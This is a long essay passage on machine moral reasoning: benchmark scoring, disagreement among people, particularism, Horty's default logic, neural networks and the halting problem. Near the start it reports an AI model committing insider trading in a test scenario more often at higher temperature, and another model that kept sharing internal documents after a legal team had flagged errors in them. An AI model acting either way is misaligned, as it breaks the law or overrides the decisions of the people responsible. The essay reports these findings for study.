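The models' average scores ranged from 0.53 for GPT-5.4 to 0.75 for Kimi K2.6. A model's score in one job was a poor predictor of its score in another. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 on the chemical leak but only 0.21 as a financial company's assistant deciding how much to tell a customer about data policies. Rewording alone could change how often a model acted by more than 50 percentage points in eight of the nine models, and by 99 points in Claude Sonnet 4.6. These were the largest changes among 15 comparisons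 for each model, so typical changes were smaller. Nobody gave the scenarios to people, and three jobs are too few to rank the models. Stronger models have come out since and may be more consistent.

A high score doesn't require much moral understanding. Several models did very well on the chemical leak by doing what the engineer asked at every level of danger, and a simple rule could do the same. Following a firm rule can also cause trouble. In the financial job, Claude Sonnet 4.6 nearly always gave the customer the details, so it was highly predictable. It kept doing so after the legal team had said the internal documents contained errors and the customer had asked to read the policy online instead.

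A model's behaviour can also depend on its temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters into the choice of each token. Libert and colleagues tested this with an existing scenario in which a model can commit insider trading. DeepSeek V3.1 did so in 5 per cent of runs at a temperature of 0 and in 53 per cent at 0.6, while GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet refused at every setting. A company can change the temperature without altering the model's weights, so the same model might break the law in one product but not in another.

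## Which standard applies when people disagree?

Every test of a machine's moral reasoning compares its answers with some standard. When nearly everyone agrees about a case, it hardly matters whose judgement the testers use. But suppose 60 per cent of a town think that the woman with the key must stop for the cyclist, and the other 40 per cent think that she may go on. A mathematical function gives exactly one output for each input, so if the input is the situation and the output is a verdict, the town's judgements don't form a single function that a machine could approximate.

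A designer can avoid this problem by having the system give something other than a single verdict, or by changing whose judgement counts.

### Five standards for the same case

| Standard | What the system should output |
|---|---|
| The majority's verdict | "She must stop" |
| The distribution of verdicts | 60 per cent "she must stop", 40 per cent "she may go on" |
| Experts' verdict | Whatever the chosen experts conclude, even if most of the town disagrees |
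| Reasonableness | Either verdict, with a good argument that deals with the injury, the promise and the ambulance |
| Moral truth | Whichever verdict is true |

The choice between the first two rows affects how a test scores a machine. A machine that always answers "she must stop" agrees with a randomly chosen resident 60 per cent of the time, while one that varies its answers in the same proportions as the town agrees only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52 per cent of the time. A test that counts matches with individual people therefore gives a higher score to the machine that never gives the minority's view.

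With more than two options, there may be no majority verdict. Suppose the woman can stay with the cyclist, stop briefly to check the injury, or walk straight on, and three equal groups rank these options from best to worst:

- stay, check, walk on;
- check, walk on, stay;
- walk on, stay, check.

The last group might think that a brief check makes the woman late without doing much good. Two-thirds of the town prefer staying to checking, two-thirds prefer checking to walking on, and two-thirds prefer walking on to staying. Whatever the machine recommends, most of the town would prefer another option. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* mentions this kind of limit on combining people's values into a single ordering.

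The distribution describes the town accurately, but it doesn't settle what the woman should do. Experts could give her a verdict, though they may be as divided as everyone else. The part of *MoReBench* that specifies a moral theory avoids this problem, because the right answer then depends on that theory.

An answer can agree with the majority and still fail the reasonableness standard. For example, "She must stop, because nobody has called for help" is a bad answer if somebody has called an ambulance, even if most people agree that she must stop.

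### Do models reproduce the disagreement?

Kierans and colleagues use the term "value problem" for the task of predicting how a population divides. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested ten language models on this task. The researchers collected 22,451 posts from the second half of 2024 on the "Am I the Asshole?" forum. Because models train on this forum, they had GPT-4o-mini retell each story in neutral terms. They kept only the 7.2 per cent that GPT-4o-mini never recognised as coming from the forum, which left 1,618 dilemmas with an average of 32 human judgements each.

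Each model judged a dilemma as many times as people had. The researchers then compared the proportions of judgements that found the original poster's behaviour acceptable:

Δ = | P_human(acceptable) − P_model(acceptable) |

In the town example, a model that answered "she must stop" every time would have a Δ of 0.4. OpenAI's models averaged about 0.25, and pooling the answers of all the models reduced Δ to 0.22. The models matched people well when more than 90 per cent of people agreed. When people were almost evenly divided, Δ rose to about 0.34 for OpenAI's models. In these cases, even the best models often gave the same verdict nearly every time, usually that the behaviour was acceptable.

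The models' reasons were also less varied. Nine of the ten values that models mentioned most were also in people's top ten, but the top ten made up 81.6 per cent of the values in the models' explanations and 35.2 per cent of those in people's. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3 per cent of the models' mentions, against 5.5 per cent of people's. Some of this difference is unsurprising, because 32 people answering a question draw on different lives, while a model's 32 answers all come from the same model.

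Russo and colleagues reduced the gap by giving the model a different set of values for each answer, drawn at random in proportion to how often people had mentioned them when discussing similar topics. The average Δ fell from 0.22 to 0.08, and in the most divided dilemmas it fell from 0.31 to 0.05. The overall improvement is better evidence for the method than the larger improvement in the most divided dilemmas. In those dilemmas, between 40 and 60 per cent of people found the behaviour acceptable, so a program that ignored the story and always reported an even split would never be wrong by more than 0.1. The same program would do badly wherever people agreed. The method also needs a large collection of people's reasons to draw from.

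The forum's users are not a representative sample of any population, and the models date from 2024 and early 2025. The experiment measured only how a model's own verdicts vary, so a model that always gives the same verdict might still correctly estimate how users split if asked.

### When people disagree with themselves

Anyone who uses a distribution of verdicts assumes that each person has a verdict to count. In the kidney study mentioned earlier, participants sometimes changed their verdicts when they saw the same pair of patients again. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) investigated why. Each session had 60 choices, including six comparisons that came up twice, and the sessions were spread over up to two weeks.

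People changed their answers more often when the comparison was difficult for them. They were also slightly less consistent when they took longer to answer, so carelessness probably doesn't fully explain the changes.

The researchers fitted a separate logistic model to each person's answers in each session. Some people relied on fewer features as the sessions went on, while others kept changing how much weight they gave each feature. Programs trained to predict people's choices were wrong 5 to 16 percentage points more often for the least stable group than for the most stable.

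Relying on fewer features could mean that people were tired or that they had worked out what mattered to them. Suppose a resident of the town thinks on Monday that the woman must stop and on Thursday that she may go on. If he was tired on Thursday, the machine should probably use his answer from Monday. If he had spent the days between thinking about what a promise is for, Thursday's answer seems better. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't distinguish these cases and that researchers should collect people's reasons too. Even then, somebody has to decide which reasons make a change legitimate, and the record of choices doesn't contain a standard for deciding this.

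### Right by luck

In *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics*, Olson (2022) objects more generally to systems that learn only from existing judgements. His examples include Tay, a chatbot that learned from the Twitter users who talked to it. Microsoft released Tay in 2016 and withdrew it the same day, after it began repeating users' abuse.

Olson argues that a system trained purely on data will adopt whatever moral beliefs its data contain. It may learn true beliefs from good data, but it would have learned the opposite beliefs just as readily from bad data, so its true beliefs are true only by luck and are not knowledge. In the town, if 11 per cent of the residents switched to the minority view, a system that followed the majority would reverse its verdict, although nothing about the cyclist had changed.

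His remedy is to give the system moral first principles, such as not harming others, and have it justify the norms it learns in terms of those principles. The system could then treat a hateful post as evidence of what some people believe without adopting the belief.

He also proposes a test, based on psychological research into how children distinguish morality from convention. Researchers would train a system on ordinary judgements, and then on the same judgements with the labels reversed. Its verdicts should change on conventions, such as what to wear to a meeting, but not on killing.

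Olson considers the objection that programmers have to choose the first principles, so the system depends on having the right programmers. He replies that very abstract principles depend less on the outlook of a particular society, but he accepts that the problem is serious. Principles abstract enough for everyone to accept would also leave the town's disagreement unresolved, because nearly everyone there would agree that injuries and promises matter, and they disagree only about what follows for the woman with the key.

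Another response is that people also learn morality from whoever raises them, yet some later reject part of what they learned. They can do this through reflective equilibrium, by adjusting their principles and judgements to fit each other. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) describes a version that also includes background theories, such as scientific ones. It starts from considered judgements, which are those not made in haste, under pressure or out of self-interest. Any of the judgements, principles or theories can then be revised.

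Suppose most people in the town would not help an injured cyclist from the next village. They also believe that pain matters whoever feels it, and they know that people in the next village feel pain as they do. These beliefs conflict, and the easiest way to reconcile them is to give up the prejudice. A critic could therefore argue against the prejudice using only the town's own beliefs, and a machine that had learned all of those beliefs could in principle do the same.

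*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) traces attempts to model this process back to a 2021 model by Claus Beisbart and colleagues, which combines logic with optimisation. That model scores a set of judgements and a theory together, based on how well the theory accounts for the judgements, how systematic the theory is, and how close the judgements remain to the original ones. It alternately improves the theory and adjusts the judgements until the score stops rising. The 2026 paper notes that earlier models dealt only with very simple sets of beliefs, and proposes a version for language models.

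*The relationship between professional and general ethics in generative AI* (2026) warns against treating such optimisation as the whole of reflective equilibrium, because an optimiser works towards an objective someone has already specified. A person reflecting might decide that she had cared too much about having a systematic theory. In Beisbart's model, that would mean changing the formula for the score.

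Reflection of this kind can correct a prejudice that conflicts with most of a system's other beliefs. It helps much less when the errors are systematic. If someone reversed every moral label in the data, including those on the principles, the result might be as coherent as the original. A child raised with only reversed labels might not do any better.

Reflection could also reduce disagreement. *Reflective Hybrid Intelligence for Meaningful Human Control in Decision-Support Systems* (2023) cites the philosopher Norman Daniels's view that wide reflective equilibrium may lead to greater moral agreement, partly because background theories make problems more tractable. Some of the 60 per cent might change their minds on learning that the cyclist's injury was minor. But others might care less about promises than their neighbours do, and the two groups could reach different but coherent equilibria.

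### Does a benchmark need moral facts?

Whether one of these equilibria would be correct is a question for metaethics, which studies the nature of moral claims and what, if anything, makes them true. Three of its positions matter here:

- Moral realism holds that there are moral facts that do not depend on what anyone thinks. The whole town could be wrong about the cyclist.
- Relativism holds that moral claims are true or false only relative to the standards of a culture or a person. "She must stop" could be true in one town and false in the next.
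- Constructivism holds that moral claims are true if a suitable procedure would lead to them, such as agreement among informed people who reason impartially.

A machine can predict the majority's verdict or the distribution of verdicts without assuming any of these positions, because what people think is an ordinary fact. Treating the majority's verdict as correct requires a crude relativism in which popular opinion determines what is right. Even a relativist might reject that, since people can misapply their own culture's standards. A relativist could instead add culture as a second input, with a separate function for each of the Moral Machine's clusters of countries. But this doesn't resolve disagreement within a culture, such as in a town divided 60 to 40.

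Relying on experts makes sense for a realist only if they are better than other people at recognising moral facts, and for a constructivist only if they are better at following the procedure, which is easier to check. The standard of moral truth is compatible with all three positions, but a tester who uses it needs a way to find out what is true.

LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, argue that any benchmark for ethics presupposes moral realism. A benchmark combines a dataset with a way of scoring answers, so it needs correct answers to score against. Some philosophers deny that moral questions have correct answers. Non-cognitivists think moral claims express attitudes and so are neither true nor false, and error theorists think all moral claims are false. LaCroix and Luccioni argue that researchers have no right to assume realism, though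 they don't claim it is mistaken. They add that even if realism is true, no dataset could cover the endless variety of rare situations a machine might meet. They recommend talking about values instead of ethics, because researchers would then have to state whose values they mean.

This is a strong objection to using a crowd's answers to measure how ethical a machine is. It is weaker against benchmarks in general, because there can be correct answers without moral realism. A law exam has correct answers even though people made the law, and relativists and constructivists also think some moral claims are true. Rare situations limit how much a good score can show, as they do in driving tests, but they don't make scoring impossible.

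Snoswell and colleagues also reject the idea of a definitive ground truth, because reasonable people hold different moral views. They recommend assessing whether a model's answers are reasonable and consistent. This requires fewer assumptions, because the assessor doesn't need to know whether the woman must stop and only has to recognise faults such as ignoring the injury, inventing a fact or drawing a conclusion that doesn't follow. Realists, relativists and constructivists can all agree that these are faults.

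Some moral assumptions remain, however. Someone could validly argue that the woman may go on because strangers' pain doesn't matter. An assessor who calls this argument unreasonable is rejecting its moral premise. Even *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, whose tests don't compare models with experts or a moral theory, assumes that a model should take a permitted option that everyone affected prefers.

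A reasonableness test also doesn't settle which of the town's two verdicts to accept if there are good arguments for both. The consistency requirement is therefore important, because without it a machine could tell the friend that the woman was free to go on, tell the cyclist that she had to stop, and pass both times.

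## Can moral judgement be reduced to principles?

If a machine had to follow stated principles, anyone could check its answers against them, so it would be easier to catch it telling different people different things. This works only if moral judgement is codifiable, meaning that a finite set of usable principles can settle particular cases. Generalists think morality is best understood in terms of principles, and particularists deny this.

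According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, the main motive for particularism is that principles commonly have exceptions, and those exceptions often have exceptions. The woman with the key should keep her promise unless she meets someone who is hurt. If somebody else is already helping him, she should still keep it, unless the helper is a frightened child.

### Aristotle's flexible ruler

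In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle warned against expecting more exactness from ethics than the subject allows. Wealth and courage are good, but both have ruined people, so general statements about them are true only for the most part. He also argued that lawmakers have to write in general terms and can't foresee every case, so a fair judge sometimes has to correct the law by asking what the lawmaker would have said about the case. He compared such corrections to the lead rulers that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to fit the stone.

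A moral rule that adapts to fit every case can't show that anything in a case is wrong. Aristotle's safeguard is the experienced person, whose judgement of the particular case rests on something like perception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) calls Aristotle a forefather of particularism, though scholars dispute whether he was a particularist himself. His remarks leave open how much a better lawmaker could achieve, since a rule may have exceptions only because it is rough.

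### Knowledge without a formula

McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, uses kindness as an example. A kind person reliably notices when a situation calls for kindness, which takes more than a habit of being gentle. Sometimes the important fact is that one person has a right, even though respecting it will upset another, and a kind person has to recognise those cases too. McDowell concludes that the virtues are a single, complex sensitivity to what situations require.

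He calls this sensitivity knowledge, which raises the question of what a virtuous person knows. If her knowledge consisted of a set of principles, we could explain each of her judgements as a deduction. For example, if one ought to help people who are hurt, and this man is hurt, then one ought to help him.

McDowell thinks no adult's moral outlook fits this model. However subtle the rules, their author will meet cases where applying them mechanically seems wrong to her, and not necessarily because she has changed her mind. Suppose the woman writes down everything she believes about promises. The next day she learns that the key opens a neighbour's house and that her friend wants it for a burglary. Her rules require her to deliver it, but she sees at once that she shouldn't, and she would have said so the day before if asked.

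But without a formula, what makes her judgements consistent rather than a series of whims? McDowell answers with an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A pupil learns to "add 2" and writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on. After 1000 he writes 1004 and 1008, and believes he is carrying on in the same way. Everything he wrote up to 1000 fits both our rule and his.

McDowell follows the philosopher Stanley Cavell in thinking that our confidence that someone will continue a number series correctly rests on shared interests, responses and a sense of what is similar to what. We tend to imagine that an inner mechanism keeps the person on course, but assuming one adds nothing to our confidence about the next step, because our evidence for it only ever covers finitely many steps. If even arithmetic depends on this shared sense, a moral judgement that openly depends on it is no less rational for lacking a formula.

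Someone who ends a moral argument with "But don't you see?" need not be relying on a hidden formula or making an arbitrary decision. A well-chosen description may persuade the other person, although it doesn't prove anything.

This is a good answer to people who think consistency requires a formula, but it doesn't establish that morality lacks one. The argument about rules applies even to "add 2", which has a formula any pocket calculator can follow, so it doesn't separate codifiable subjects from uncodifiable ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that particularism of this kind would be true wherever people apply concepts, which makes it less of a threat to traditional moral theory. To support the claim that every moral code fails, McDowell relies on Aristotle and on what should seem plausible "to an unprejudiced eye". Experience partly supports him, but people usually write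 moral codes to be short enough to remember.

### When a promise stops counting

Jonathan Dancy based his case for particularism on holism about reasons, the view that a feature which favours an act in one case may be irrelevant in another, or even count against the act. For example, the humour of a remark is often a reason to make it, but at a funeral it might be a reason to keep quiet.

Holists have names for the facts that change what a feature does, and the key-and-cyclist case can illustrate them:

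- The friend's plan to burgle the house is a defeater, because it stops the promise from counting at all.
- That the friend still wants the key is an enabler, because the promise wouldn't count without it.
- Her need for insulin is an intensifier, which makes the promise count for more.
- A spare key at the neighbour's would be an attenuator, which makes it count for less.

A defeated reason is different from an outweighed one. If the cyclist's injury merely outweighs the promise, the woman still owes her friend an apology for being late, but few people would think she owes a burglar an apology. McDowell describes something similar to defeat when he writes that, for a courageous person, danger is "silenced" as a reason for running away.

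The argument from holism to particularism runs roughly as follows. Any feature that counts in favour of an act in one situation could count differently in another. A moral principle requires a feature to count the same way in every situation. So there are no true moral principles.

The second premise is the weak one, because a principle can include the conditions under which a feature counts. On one reading of Kant, a person's happiness is a reason for an act only if pursuing it is compatible with the moral law. Kant is a holist about happiness on that reading, and he still firmly believed in principles. Dancy replied that even if holism is compatible with principles, the principles would be "cosmic accidents", since nothing would guarantee a pattern in when a feature counts and when it doesn't. His critics answer that this depends on what moral properties are. For example, if being good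 simply is being a pleasure without malice, then it is no accident that malicious pleasures don't count.

Other philosophers reject holism itself. They say the complete reason is a promise freely made, for a legitimate purpose, to someone who still wants it kept, and that this larger reason always counts in the same way. But such large combinations of facts seldom recur, and people rarely seem to act on all of those facts; the woman, for instance, set out because she had promised.

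Selim Berker raised a different problem for particularism in 2007. Suppose a function takes all the reasons in a case, with the direction of each, and returns a verdict. Berker argued that particularists like Dancy must deny that anyone could express this function in finite form. But then they have difficulty explaining what "counting in favour" means, because they have no general account of what a reason contributes to the verdict. If they accept that the function has a finite form, they accept many exceptionless principles.

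### Principles with built-in qualifications

In 1930, W. D. Ross proposed a list of basic duties, such as keeping promises, showing gratitude and not harming people. Each duty always has some force, but another may outweigh it in a particular case, and his principles don't determine when. The key-and-cyclist case is therefore no exception to his principle about promises. The promise still has force, and the woman has to judge whether it matters more than the injury.

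Ross's list of duties would supply the features of a situation for a machine to record, but not the verdict. Holists also object that a promise to help a burglar gives no reason at all to help him. A defender of Ross could reply that it gives a slight reason, or that a promise to assist a crime never creates a duty. The second reply seems better, but it adds a condition to the principle that promises should be kept, and many more conditions may be needed.

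Richard Holton puts all the conditions into one clause. His version of the principle would be that if an act breaks a promise, *and that's it*, then the act is wrong. "That's it" means that no other principle overrides this one, given the facts. When the woman learns about the burglary, her earlier argument remains valid, but one of its premises turns out to be false. Holton is still a kind of particularist, because he thinks that every moral truth has a principle that explains it, but that no finite set of principles explains them all.

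A machine that used Holton's principle would have to establish that "that's it" was true, meaning that nothing else about the situation mattered. This is the problem of relevance again.

Pekka Väyrynen's hedged principles tie exceptions to whatever explains why the feature normally counts. Suppose promises matter because people need to rely on one another in their legitimate plans. Breaking a promise is then wrong unless that basis is missing, as it is with the burglary. This hedge is short, and unlike a list of exceptions it can cover cases nobody has thought of. However, someone still has to recognise which plans are legitimate.

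Some particularists accept a weaker kind of generality, in which certain features have a default role. Pain, for example, is bad by default, so further explanation is needed only when a pain isn't bad. One suggestion is that such defaults rest on what is normal. Väyrynen (2004), in *Particularism and Default Reasons*, argues that "normal" can't simply mean "usual". How often a default reason counts then depends on how the world happens to be, which is outside the scope of a theory of reasons. Default reasons therefore give particularism no special support, and a generalist can accept them too.

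### The burglary in default logic

John Horty's book *Reasons as Defaults* (2012) turns this idea into a nonmonotonic logic, in which learning a new fact can remove a conclusion as well as add one. Thomason (2012), in a review of the same name, notes that the logic is fairly simple if one postpones the technical complications, and a simplified version is enough for the burglary example.

A default such as promised ⇒ deliver supports its conclusion without guaranteeing it. The encoding needs three:

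- δ₁: promised ⇒ deliver
- δ₂: burglary ⇒ out(δ₁)
- δ₃: burglary ⇒ ¬deliver

Here out(δ₁) means that δ₁ is out of play. To reach a verdict, the program looks for a stable set of defaults. A set *S* is stable if it contains exactly the defaults that meet three conditions:

1. The premise follows from the facts and the conclusions of *S*.
2. *S* does not put the default out of play.
3. *S* does not contradict its conclusion.

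In the ordinary case, the only fact is "promised". The premises of δ₂ and δ₃ don't hold, and nothing excludes δ₁, so the stable set is {δ₁} and the woman should deliver the key.

When the fact "burglary" is added, the premise of δ₂ holds and nothing excludes or contradicts δ₂, so it belongs in the set and excludes δ₁. The default δ₃ also meets the conditions, so the stable set is {δ₂, δ₃}, and the woman should not deliver the key.

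For Horty, a fact is a reason when it triggers a default that has not been excluded. The promise is therefore a reason in the first case but no reason at all in the second, as holism allows, even though the same three defaults govern both.

The full version of the logic can also represent one reason outweighing another, because it lets a designer rank the defaults. If δ₃ ranks above δ₁ and δ₂ is missing, the verdict on the burglary is the same, but the promise is still a reason, though a stronger one outweighs it. The program could use this difference to decide whether the woman owes her friend an apology.

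Exceptions to exceptions work in the same way. Suppose the neighbour has locked a child in the house, and the friend plans to get her out and take the neighbour's laptop as evidence. A program that classifies this as burglary needs a fourth default:

- δ₄: rescue ⇒ out(δ₂) ∧ out(δ₃)

Nothing excludes δ₄, so it excludes δ₂ and δ₃. With δ₂ excluded, nothing excludes δ₁ any longer. The stable set is {δ₁, δ₄}, and the woman should deliver the key after all.

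### Can anyone finish the list of exclusions?

A designer can add a default for any exception that somebody thinks of, so holism by itself is no obstacle to a formal system. But the designer may never finish. The friend may have extracted the promise by threats, released the woman from it, or died that afternoon, or the two of them may have been rehearsing a play. All of these possibilities are plausible, and each needs a default, as do the exceptions to it.

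Moral vocabulary makes the list much shorter. If δ₂ and δ₃ had the premise "wrongful purpose" instead of "burglary", they would cover burglary, blackmail and kidnapping. The program would also no longer need δ₄, because neither default would apply to rescuing a child, which is not a wrongful purpose. But before the program could use these defaults, something would have to judge whether the purpose was wrongful.

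A designer who uses only descriptive words therefore faces a list with no obvious end. Using moral words shortens the list, but applying it then takes moral judgement. This need not be circular, because further defaults could define "wrongful" through theft, threats and injury, and so on down to descriptions that contain no moral terms. But that process may never end. Generalists can leave the matter open, since a principle can guide people well without being an algorithm. Anyone who wants to program the principles has to claim that the process ends or accept a machine that is sometimes wrong.

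### Must right acts have something in common?

A well-known reason to expect the process to stop comes from the way people learn moral words. *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (Jackson, Pettit and Smith, 2000) begins with someone whose moral judgement of an act changes each time she learns a new descriptive fact about it. She judges the act wrong when she hears that it broke a promise, right when she learns that breaking the promise saved a life, and wrong again when she finds out that many more lives were lost as a result.

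Their argument can be set out in four steps:

1. People learn to use "right" from a finite number of examples.
2. They then apply it to new cases, and largely agree about them.
3. They could not do this if right acts had nothing in common that a description could capture.
4. So right acts share a descriptive pattern, however complicated.

Tsu (2013), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, defines the shapelessness thesis as the claim that the acts to which a moral term correctly applies have no natural feature in common. Jackson, Pettit and Smith object that words apply to things because of how those things are, so if "right" applied to acts with nothing in common, it would be hard to see what a speaker meant by it. Tsu finds this argument unconvincing and thinks shapeless particularism is still viable.

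McDowell had already questioned the third step in 1979. Teachers show a pupil what to do in a few instances and talk a little about why, without stating a universal principle, yet the pupil handles new cases correctly. A generalist explains this by saying the pupil has grasped a formula. McDowell thinks this makes the achievement more mysterious, since the pupil would have to guess a formula that no teacher can state. He prefers to say that such teaching makes people who share a human nature and way of life sensitive to new kinds of similarity.

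This is a plausible account of how children learn, but it doesn't remove the pattern. If people who have learned the word tend to agree about new cases, then the acts they call right at least share a tendency to strike such people as right. The pattern may be useless as a principle, because we would have to ask those people which acts fit it. So we can accept that a pattern exists and still doubt that anyone could write it down in terms a stranger could apply.

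According to Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge, people with practical wisdom judge reliably in a full range of new circumstances. They argue that this would be impossible unless a finite number of considerations could serve as reasons, and a finite number of conditions defeated or enabled those reasons in regular ways. Some critics reply that nobody is that wise. If even the best judges can fail in completely new circumstances, their success elsewhere requires much of morality to be regular, but not all of it.

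### Three claims about codification

The dispute is easier to assess if we separate three things that "morality is not codifiable" might mean:

1. No *short list* of principles is enough to settle every case.
2. No *finite statement* of any kind is enough.
3. No *algorithm* is enough.

The second claim is the strongest. A program is a finite text, so if no finite statement is enough, no algorithm is either. But a finite statement may be enough even if no algorithm is. "Do whatever produces the most well-being" is a finite statement, and a utilitarian thinks it determines the answer in every case, but it contains no procedure for finding that answer. Similarly, "buy low and sell high" describes success on the stock market but doesn't help an investor decide what to buy. Whether there are standards that no possible procedure could apply is a question about the limits of computation.

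Exceptions like the burglary support the first claim, at least if the principles must be usable without further moral judgement. They don't establish the second, because a long list might include every exception.

Taken literally, the second claim is also easy to refute for a machine that reads short texts. A vocabulary of 20,000 words allows about 10⁴³⁰ texts of up to 100 words, which is far more than anyone could store but still finite. If every text that describes a case has a correct verdict, then a finite table of correct verdicts exists in principle. A similar table follows from supervenience, the widely accepted view that two situations can't differ morally unless they differ in some other way. Particularists needn't be troubled by this, because both sides generally agree that such a table wouldn't count as a set of principles, since it would be full of irrelevant details and explain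 nothing. The interesting version of the second claim is therefore that no finite set of *explanatory* principles is enough.

### Learning to judge without principles

Particularists have long been interested in neural networks because a network can learn to classify cases without being given principles. A network can also represent holism, the view that a feature's moral weight depends on the other features present, more easily than the survey model described earlier. That model added 1.2 to an option's score whenever the option kept a promise, so a burglary could outweigh the promise but could not stop it from counting in the option's favour. To change that, a designer would have to add a column for the combination of promise and burglary, and ten yes-or-no features have 1,013 combinations of two or more.

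A single unit in a network can do the same job. Let *p* be 1 if there is a promise, and *b* be 1 if the purpose is burglary, with 0 otherwise. The unit computes

*h* = max(0, *p* − *b*)

and the network adds 1.2*h* to the score for delivering the key. With a promise and no burglary, *h* is 1 and the promise has its full weight. With both, *h* is 0 and the promise contributes nothing. During training, a network can arrive at units like this without anyone having listed the combination. In this tiny example a person can still read the unit as a principle, but in a large network a combination like this may be spread over thousands of units.

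In 2005, Gilbert Harman drew on machine learning theory to explain how particularists might reason. In ordinary induction, a learner infers a general rule from known cases and applies it to a new one. In transduction, an idea from the computer scientist Vladimir Vapnik, the learner goes from the known cases to the new one without first settling on a rule for all possible cases. Harman suggested that a person might reach a justified moral judgement in a similar way. A transductive method is still an algorithm, so his suggestion gives some support to the first claim but none to the third.

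Marcello Guarini tested a related suggestion of Dancy's in 2006. He trained a small neural network on simple descriptions of people killing others or letting them die. The descriptions included motives and consequences, and each case was labelled acceptable or unacceptable. The network learned to classify some new cases without any explicit moral principles. Guarini still thought principles had a role, because people also reclassify cases. Someone may notice that she has treated two similar cases differently, ask what distinguishes them, and change her mind about one. He argued that principles explain this process best. His network was tiny by current standards and its cases were highly simplified, so the experiment shows what is possible but isn't evidence about moral judgement in general.

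Few designers of moral machines took up particularism, and Tolmeijer and colleagues found only two papers that followed it. Learning without stated principles has since become routine with language models. Developers may also write guidelines for these models, but the models learn to judge cases mostly from examples.

### What would a good network refute?

Suppose a network with a trillion weights judged new cases of every kind as well as the wisest people do. It would be an algorithm, so the third claim would be false for the cases it could handle. Its weights and code would also be a finite text, far shorter than a table of 10⁴³⁰ entries. To judge new cases correctly, the network would have to use regularities in them. Its success would therefore be strong evidence for the pattern that Jackson, Pettit and Smith inferred, although the pattern might include the reactions of the people whose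 judgements the network had learned from.

The first claim would still hold, because a network with a trillion weights is not a short list of principles, and such a network's success wouldn't make one easier to find. Researchers eventually matched a neural network on the Moral Machine data with a readable model by adding exceptions, but those dilemmas used only a few kinds of fact, and nobody has done the same for moral cases in general.

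We also couldn't be certain that the network judged well. Wittgenstein's pupil passed every test up to 1000 and then went wrong, and a network that has judged 10,000 cases wisely might do the same on the next. We trust people despite the same uncertainty, but McDowell bases that trust on shared human responses, and we have less reason to assume that a network shares them. Current models' verdicts can change with the narrator's point of view, and the models don't yet judge well enough for whether to trust them to be a pressing question.

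A particularist could accept all this and reply that the network's weights are not principles. No single weight corresponds to a morally relevant feature or explains why the burglary silences the promise. The network would then be finite and very useful, but it would not codify morality. Dancy might even welcome it, since he held in one version of his view that moral thought doesn't depend on a suitable supply of principles, and a machine that judged well without them would be an example.

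McDowell's argument also leaves room for such a machine. He allows that scientists might have good reason to predict a person's behaviour from a physiological mechanism, but he denies that such a mechanism amounts to grasping a rule. He imagines someone who continues a number series correctly after 1000 but feels as if habit has taken over from reason, and no longer sees the numbers as going on in the same way. On McDowell's view, a network could likewise produce the right verdicts without seeing what the situation requires.

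This reply is consistent, but accepting it means giving up a conclusion that some critics of machine ethics want. In 2015, Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued that if no list of rules can capture human moral judgement, then even a sophisticated robot can't replicate it. That inference holds for robots that follow lists of rules a person could write. It doesn't by itself extend to a trained network, which can learn to give verdicts that nobody knows how to derive from principles. To reach that case, they need their further claim that moral judgement takes abilities that robots lack in principle, such as perceiving certain facts as moral considerations.

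## Do the limits of computation rule out machine moral reasoning?

A principle can determine the answer in every case without giving a procedure for finding it. Mathematicians have proved that some precisely stated questions have no such procedure, and some people have argued from this that machines can't reason morally. Other questions have a procedure, but it would take longer than anyone could wait.

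### Programs that never stop

In 1936, Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that works on an endless tape divided into squares. Each square is blank or holds a symbol. The machine looks at one square at a time and follows a finite table of instructions, such as "if you are in state 3 and see a 1, write a 0, move left and go to state 7". It halts if it reaches a state that means stop. Some machines never halt, such as one whose only instruction is "move right and stay in the same state", which will run forever.

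This machine is simple, but it can do anything an ordinary computer can, only more slowly. According to the Church–Turing thesis, it can also compute whatever a person could work out by following fixed instructions with pencil and paper. Nobody can prove the thesis, because "following fixed instructions" is an informal idea, but almost all computer scientists accept it.

The halting problem is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop. Running the program doesn't always settle this, because a program that is still running after a year might stop the next day.

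Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program would eventually stop. Suppose there were such a program, called Checker. We could use it to build another program, Contrary, which takes a program's text as input and uses Checker to determine whether that program would stop if given its own text. If Checker answers yes, Contrary runs forever, and if it answers no, Contrary stops. Suppose we give Contrary its own text. If it would stop, Checker answers yes and Contrary runs forever. If it would run forever, Checker answers no and Contrary stops. Both cases are contradictions, so Checker can't exist.

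Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this result to properties that depend only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs. Unless all programs have the property or none do, no procedure can tell for every program whether it has the property.

For example, suppose we want a test for whether a program ever advises someone to abandon a dying person. Take any program B and write a new program that, whatever case it receives, first runs B and then answers "abandon him". The new program gives this advice if and only if B stops. A test that worked on every program would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

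### The drone that can't make up its mind

Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, uses the halting problem to argue that machines which learn their moral principles from data can't be moral agents. The argument has five steps:

1. Any yes-or-no moral question can take the form "does action *x* have moral property P?"
2. Human moral reasoning also requires the answer to be consistent with the agent's existing commitments.
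3. A moral agent must be able to reach a new decision in all circumstances and in the time available. An agent that carries on as before because it couldn't finish calculating is not acting morally.
4. Because of the halting problem, no separate "Moral Checking Machine" can establish with certainty whether an artificial agent will reach a decision or calculate for ever.
5. So these machines can't be moral agents.

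In Passamonti's example, a military drone has learned commitments to destroy military targets, minimise collateral damage and respect international law. After it chooses to strike an air base, civilians gather beside the target, and the drone must reconsider. If its calculation never ends, it will hit the base without having reached a new decision.

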